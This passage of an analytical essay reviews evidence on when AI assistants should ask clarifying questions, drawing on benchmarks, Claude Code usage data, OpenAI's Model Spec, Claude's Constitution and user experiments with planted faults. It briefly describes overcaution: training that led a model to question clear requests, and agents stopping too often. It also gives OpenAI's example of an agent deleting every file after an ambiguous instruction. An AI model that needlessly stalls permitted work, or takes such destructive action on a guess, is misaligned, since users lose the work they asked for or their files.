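| None of these | "Join now, Supplier! or Supplier, Join us! which one is better?" | Do neither | 96.1% |

Overall, the models scored about 23%, close to the 24% a model would get by never asking anything. But a model that always asked for clarification would score 50%, because asking is the correct response to half of the test requests. Shaikh and colleagues raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 54.5% by adding an instruction to clarify or follow up whenever a prediction model expected trouble. That is only slightly better than always asking, and they had trained the prediction model the same way as the model that selected the test requests.

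The selection method is also weak. The prediction model ranked a message that led to a given kind of reply above one that didn't about 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. Keeping only its correct and most confident predictions helps, but a correct prediction shows how one user reacted to one reply, not that a question would have helped. A model can usefully answer "What causes tailbone pain?" with a list of common causes. Another request is for a prediction of a football match between Blackburn Rovers and West Bromwich Albion. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that some requests in this group need live information the models didn't have. For those requests, the model should search or abstain, but RIFTS gives credit only for asking.

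### Claude Code

WildChat's conversations are from 2024 or earlier, when people mostly used models to produce text. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analyzes 500,000 more recent interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Claude itself judged the complexity of each task for the analysis. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but by a smaller margin. In a later article about building trustworthy agents, Anthropic describes the same pattern, writing that Claude's rate of checking in roughly doubles while users interrupt "only slightly more frequently".

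Anthropic suggests that Claude therefore has some sense of its own uncertainty. That is plausible, but complex tasks also contain more points to ask about. An agent with no sense of which points mattered, asking about a random tenth of all open points, would ask at least one question in 10% of tasks with one open point and in 27% of tasks with three.

Claude also sorted the reasons for 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The table shows the most common ones.

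| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic data | 21% | Claude was taking too long, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
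| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only 13% of the stops were about a vague or incomplete request. Offering a choice between approaches can also be a clarifying question, if Claude doesn't know which the user prefers. Asking for a password or approval is different, because Claude may already know what the user wants. How often Claude checks in is therefore a poor estimate of how often it asks about ambiguity.

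The most common reason users interrupt is the closest these data come to a sign that the agent asks too few questions. If a user stops the agent to supply missing context, the agent might have obtained it sooner by asking. But the category also includes corrections, and a user may be correcting a programming error that no question would have prevented.

Interruptions also depend on how closely people watch. New users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A wrong assumption may not lead to an interruption, either because a user who approves every step catches it at that point or because a user who has left the agent running doesn't notice it.

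Some agents may have nobody to ask. In a separate sample of 998,481 actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, a person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of cases. Anthropic found that Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, though some systems may have human review that the data don't show. When nobody can reply in time, the agent has to infer the missing context or leave the step undone. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so most wrong guesses could probably be corrected, but a rare one might still do serious damage.

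### Needed questions and missing ones

A log records what users typed but not what they meant, so a clarification rate doesn't show whether the model asked about the right requests. A model with a 2% rate might ask about exactly the 2% of requests that need clarification, or about a random 2% when 30% need it. Anthropic similarly notes of its own data that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It says the rate may also be affected by product features such as Plan Mode, in which Claude shows the user its plan for approval before starting work.

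Logs are also poor evidence of whether failing to ask a clarifying question did harm. Suppose a user asks who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*, gets the name for the wrong film and closes the window. In the log, this looks the same as a conversation with a satisfied user. Corrections are more informative, but users correct only the mistakes they notice and bother to mention. Some corrections also come from users who have changed their minds, which the model couldn't have anticipated.

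Even a clear failure doesn't show what would have happened if the model had asked. The user might not have known the answer, or the model might have misused it. A company could find out by having its assistant ask in a random half of similar cases and comparing the results, but neither Anthropic nor Shaikh and colleagues did this.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. The February 2025 version contained the rule "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate", which Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists as a guideline. Guidelines are weak defaults that a model can set aside if the context suggests the user wants something else.

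The October 2025 version applied the idea to agents. OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files after a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid this, the model should identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals and ask questions "as appropriate". An August 2026 update made two changes that bear more on abstaining than on asking. It clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their limits (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026).

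OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and not only their specific instructions. The new version has a subsection called "consider context carefully", which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want.

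Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old. By his account, when a request is ambiguous, the model should cover all the possibilities if it can, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. It should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection. The Spec's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. Because that request is clear, the model would be checking whether the user still wants it after thinking again.

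The Spec also limits inference. It warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and tells the model not to treat a prediction of what the user might eventually decide as a decision already made. An agent's prediction that the user will approve a purchase therefore doesn't count as approval.

Under the guidance on context that Mowshowitz reports, the model should adjust to what it knows about the user without overgeneralising or overriding the details of the request, and should work this information in "silently or naturally" when possible. This avoids tiresome reminders of what the assistant remembers, but if the model silently uses an old preference that no longer applies, the user has less chance to notice and correct it.

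Mowshowitz also criticises many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which gives the model little guidance on difficult cases. The rules describe OpenAI's goals for its models rather than their actual behaviour. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Claude's Constitution and training

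Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's Constitution, which it uses in training. Anthropic quotes it as favouring "raising concerns, seeking clarification, or declining to proceed" over acting on assumptions. For an agent, this comes close to a three-action policy of proceeding, asking or declining.

Anthropic also distinguishes gaps the agent can fill by research from questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle. Its own example shows that this distinction doesn't decide every case. Claude is submitting receipts from a business trip, and the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly limit. Claude doesn't know the limit, so it might ask whether to fetch the expense policy from the company's shared drive. Claude could look up the limit itself, but the user's reply gives it permission to open the drive.

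The two companies' rules lead to similar behaviour when an action is hard to undo. In AgentAbstain, an agent is told to "finalize" a draft email, which could mean sending it or only saving it. The agent can't act on both readings, so under OpenAI's rules it should ask or take the safer option of saving the draft. The line from the Constitution also favours asking over sending the email on a guess.

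OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules could differ more on a harmless factual question. For the snake question, OpenAI's advice to cover the possibilities would lead the model to name both actors. Read literally, the Constitution's line would favour asking which film the user meant, although the line appears in a discussion of agents and Anthropic may not intend it for trivia. OpenAI's "as appropriate" and Anthropic's general preference for caution both leave the model to judge how likely and how serious a misunderstanding must be before it asks.

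Anthropic states that it trains Claude on this judgement directly, by constructing ambiguous situations and reinforcing the choice to pause instead of assuming. It recognises that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. However, its description doesn't include matching scenarios in which the right choice is to carry on. Training without such scenarios can lead a model to question clear requests too, as it did with AskBench.

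Anthropic presents the doubled rate of checking in as a sign of what this training achieves. Without data from a version of Claude that didn't have the training, it is impossible to tell how much of the increase comes from the training and how much from the tasks.

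## Experiments with people who are asked questions

A clarifying question can improve an answer and still do harm if the user then reads the answer less carefully. Only experiments with people can show whether this happens. In the experiments so far, people mostly liked being asked, as long as the questions were good. But in the one experiment where mistakes were planted in the answers, people who had first answered clarifying questions accepted more of the faulty answers.

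### Whether people mind the questions

Tix (2024), in *Follow-Up Questions Improve Documents Generated by Large Language Models*, had 65 people request short documents such as letters and emails. A model asked three questions about each request, then wrote one document using the replies and another using only the original request. People preferred the document based on their replies in 41 of 71 cases and the other in 25. In the 36 cases where they went on to refine one or both documents, the preference narrowed to 18 against 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their corrections may have supplied some of the information that the questions had collected.

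Most participants (59%) disagreed that the questions were annoying, and 74% agreed that answering had made them think about their request in new ways. The value-of-information formula leaves out this benefit because it treats the user's wishes as fixed. In an earlier pilot, people saw little value in questions about details such as their name, which they could easily add later.

People also welcomed questions about their health. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies at Google with 163 people. In the first, eight of ten participants preferred an assistant that asked questions for at least four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. In the second, the assistant placed its questions inconsistently within long answers, and only one of ten participants replied to them directly. Another took them for "rhetorical questions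 to consider".

In the largest study, 130 people discussed their own health questions with two assistants, in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version trained to ask questions, which showed its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. People were more satisfied with the second assistant on five of six measures, including helpfulness and efficiency. But when they compared the two directly, they had no clear preference for which to use next time. Since the assistants differed in layout as well as behaviour, the questions may not fully explain the higher satisfaction. Sayres and colleagues also did not measure whether people noticed mistakes in the answers.

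Answering a clarifying question can take longer than designers expect. In *Do Images Clarify?* (Siro, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025), 36 people took an average of 78 seconds to answer each question about a search topic, although their answers were only about 11 words long. They were acting out someone else's search, so people with their own request might be quicker. About 61% preferred questions with a picture, but their answers to questions without one led to better search results.

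People also make mistakes when they reply. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (2020), users looking for a product were willing to answer 11 to 21 questions on average, but 12% to 17% of their answers contradicted the description of the product they wanted. A simulated user with a complete description of its goal would rarely make such mistakes.

### Good and bad questions

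In *Asking Clarifying Questions*, Zou, Sun and colleagues varied the quality of the questions that a search engine showed to 89 people. When the task was to research a holiday in Bellevue, Washington, a high-quality question asked which Bellevue the user meant and listed five options, while a low-quality one asked what they would like to know about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The table compares searches with no questions, searches with questions that were all of the same quality, and searches where a question appeared every time and at least one was of high quality.

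| Questions shown | Satisfaction (1 to 5) | Relevant results found | Time | Relevant results per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.86 | 67 s | 1.7 |
| Low quality only | 3.00 | 2.17 | 69 s | 1.9 |
| Medium quality only | 3.63 | 1.58 | 56 s | 1.7 |
| High quality only | 3.65 | 2.96 | 90 s | 2.0 |
| A question every time | 3.32 | 2.47 | 109 s | 1.4 |

People did best when the system showed a question only when it had a good one. Seeing a question with every search made them slower than seeing none. However, none of the differences in this table from searching without questions is statistically significant, and there were only four search tasks.

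Satisfaction was also a poor guide to performance. People who saw only low-quality questions were the least satisfied, yet they found relevant results slightly faster than people who saw none. People who saw medium-quality questions were almost as satisfied as those who saw high-quality ones, but found about half as many relevant results. *Users Meet Clarifying Questions* (Zou, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2023) concluded from another user study that medium-quality questions are harmful too, and that showing no question may be better.

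### Whether people still check the answer

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) planted mistakes to see whether people would catch them, which none of the studies above did. In their online experiment, 180 people each used an assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Half got a response at once, and half answered two clarifying questions first.

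Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a stated requirement with an unstated preference. In one task, the participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, but the brief omitted whether they would rather fit it themselves or pay someone. The assistant asked about the preferences in two of the three parts, followed the participant's choices there, and picked an option at random for the third. When it asked no questions, it picked all three at random.

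Each participant saw three responses from the assistant, two of which broke one requirement each. For example, a response might recommend fitting the lock yourself, as the participant wanted, but mention that a bracket would take two weeks to arrive. The brief stayed on the screen, so participants could find the fault by comparing the response with it. They could accept the response unchanged, or mark paragraphs and write what they wanted the assistant to do about them.

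| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Felt a need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| Time reviewing the response | 80.7 s | 55.0 s | Yes |
| Correct responses accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Faulty responses accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | Yes |
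| Faulty paragraphs left unmarked | 57% | 66% | No |
| Faults named in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Faults that people later said they had noticed | 50% | 40% | No |
| Responses for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% | No |

The questions made people feel better understood and more satisfied, and few found them an effort. They also made people more likely to accept the response that followed. Acceptance rose by 15 points for correct responses and 13 points for faulty ones, so people distinguished the two about as well as before.

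Some of that extra acceptance was deserved, because the responses fitted people's preferences better. Requests for a different option because of taste fell from 19% of all responses to 11%. This complicates the result for faulty responses, because someone who disliked the suggested lock and never noticed the two-week delay would still count as rejecting a faulty response. Requests based on taste fell from 18% to about 11% of faulty responses, which could account for part of the 13-point rise.

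The measures that concern the fault itself are therefore better evidence about checking. On all of them, detection was lower among people who had been asked questions, but none of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. Zheng and colleagues rightly caution that this does not rule out an effect. A larger experiment might confirm a drop of eight or ten points, or find that it was due to chance.

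The shorter review time is also ambiguous. People spent less time even on correct responses (53.3 seconds, down from 75.5), so the difference doesn't come only from time spent on faults. But those who had answered questions had already thought about two of the three parts, so they may have read faster. The review time doesn't include the time they spent answering.

### Why faults near a question were accepted more often

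The clearest evidence comes from within the group that answered questions. These people accepted the response unchanged 60% of the time when the fault was in a part that a question had touched, compared with 43% when it was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about. They named the fault in 23% of cases when a question had touched that part and in 37% when none had. That 37% is almost the same as the 38% for people who answered no questions, which suggests that people scrutinized the response less mainly on the topics they had been asked about.

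Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that discussing a topic makes it feel settled. In conversation, people ask and answer questions until they are confident enough that they understand each other to move on. Linguists call this grounding. Someone who says they will fit the lock themselves and then reads a plan for doing so may feel that installation is dealt with, but the exchange established only their preference and did not address the deadline.

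The second explanation is that the tailored paragraph looks right to users because it contains their own choice. A paragraph with a randomly chosen option may suit them less well, so they read it more closely. Dislike of random options alone can't explain the gap between 60% and 43%, because every response in this group contained one such paragraph, wherever the fault was. Tailoring would have to change how critically users read each paragraph, or how much they mind a fault in it.

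The experiment can't separate these explanations, because everyone who answered questions also received a response tailored to their answers. Another experiment could ask questions and ignore the replies, or tailor responses to preferences from a survey weeks earlier. If faults still went unnoticed more often when the replies were ignored, the exchange itself would be responsible. The combined effect may matter more to a designer deciding whether to ask, because real assistants both ask questions and tailor their responses.

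Reading time doesn't explain the gap either. People spent about as long on responses with a fault near a question as on those with a fault elsewhere, though the study recorded only the total time per response, not which paragraphs they read closely.

### What prepared responses leave out

Zheng and colleagues wrote the possible paragraphs in advance, so both groups received the same number of faults. This made the comparison fair but excluded the main benefit of asking, which is that the reply can prevent mistakes. If people accept 39% of faulty responses without questions and 52% with them, questions reduce the number of faulty responses that people accept only if they reduce the number of faulty responses by more than a quarter:

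$$\frac{0.39}{0.52} = 0.75$$

A question about a missing fact could easily do that. In AmbigQA, for example, one reply often determines which answer is right. A question about a preference is less likely to prevent the faults in this experiment, because the responses broke requirements the user had already stated.

The participants' choices also had no consequences for them, such as a late lock. They sent a prewritten request and picked from two options for each question. They might have read more carefully if they had been spending their own money. But two-thirds of the responses were faulty, which may have made people more suspicious than they would be of an assistant that is usually right.

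Factual errors may be even harder to catch. In a pilot with 21 people, six found the broken requirement, but only one found a factual error that contradicted the sources. The main experiment therefore left out factual errors, so it can't show whether questions make people check facts less.

### Measuring satisfaction, accuracy and checking

Researchers often judge clarifying questions by how users feel. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) defines a useful question as one that leads to higher satisfaction. By that definition, the questions about the smart lock were useful, even though people accepted more faulty plans after answering them.

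Final accuracy measures whether the answer is right, but not what the user does with it. If two assistants make the same number of mistakes, the one whose users check its answers more can leave them with fewer mistakes. A simulated user can't show how carefully a person would read, either. In REVOIR's tests, people accepted more than half of the answers that the simulated user had rejected.

To measure how well people check a model's responses, researchers need to plant known faults, both in the parts that a question covered and in the parts it didn't. They also need to include correct responses, since a person who rejects everything would catch every fault. They should separate complaints about the fault from complaints about taste, because an acceptance rate combines the two.

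Self-reports alone are not enough to establish whether people check an AI's work. Of the 180 participants, 143 had reported that they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. Of those who answered questions, 81% agreed that being asked made them trust the response more, but their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly from the other group's.

People also didn't always act on the faults they noticed. When they later reported having noticed the problem, they had left the faulty paragraph unmarked in 24% of cases. When they reported only a suspicion that something was wrong, they had left it unmarked in 90% of cases, about as often as when they reported noticing nothing (92%). They gave these reports after the researchers had explained the faults, so hindsight may have influenced their answers.

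Zheng and colleagues suggest that an assistant should double-check the parts of its answer related to the questions it asked, because users are least likely to catch mistakes there. It could also ask the user to compare the plan with their requirements before accepting it. They tested neither idea. Another common remedy is to link to sources. Zheng and colleagues report that *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources help people reject wrong answers, whereas explanations make people rely on answers more. But sources would not have revealed that the bracket would arrive too late, because the faulty paragraph reported its source accurately. The user needed to see the two-week delivery time next to the one-week deadline.
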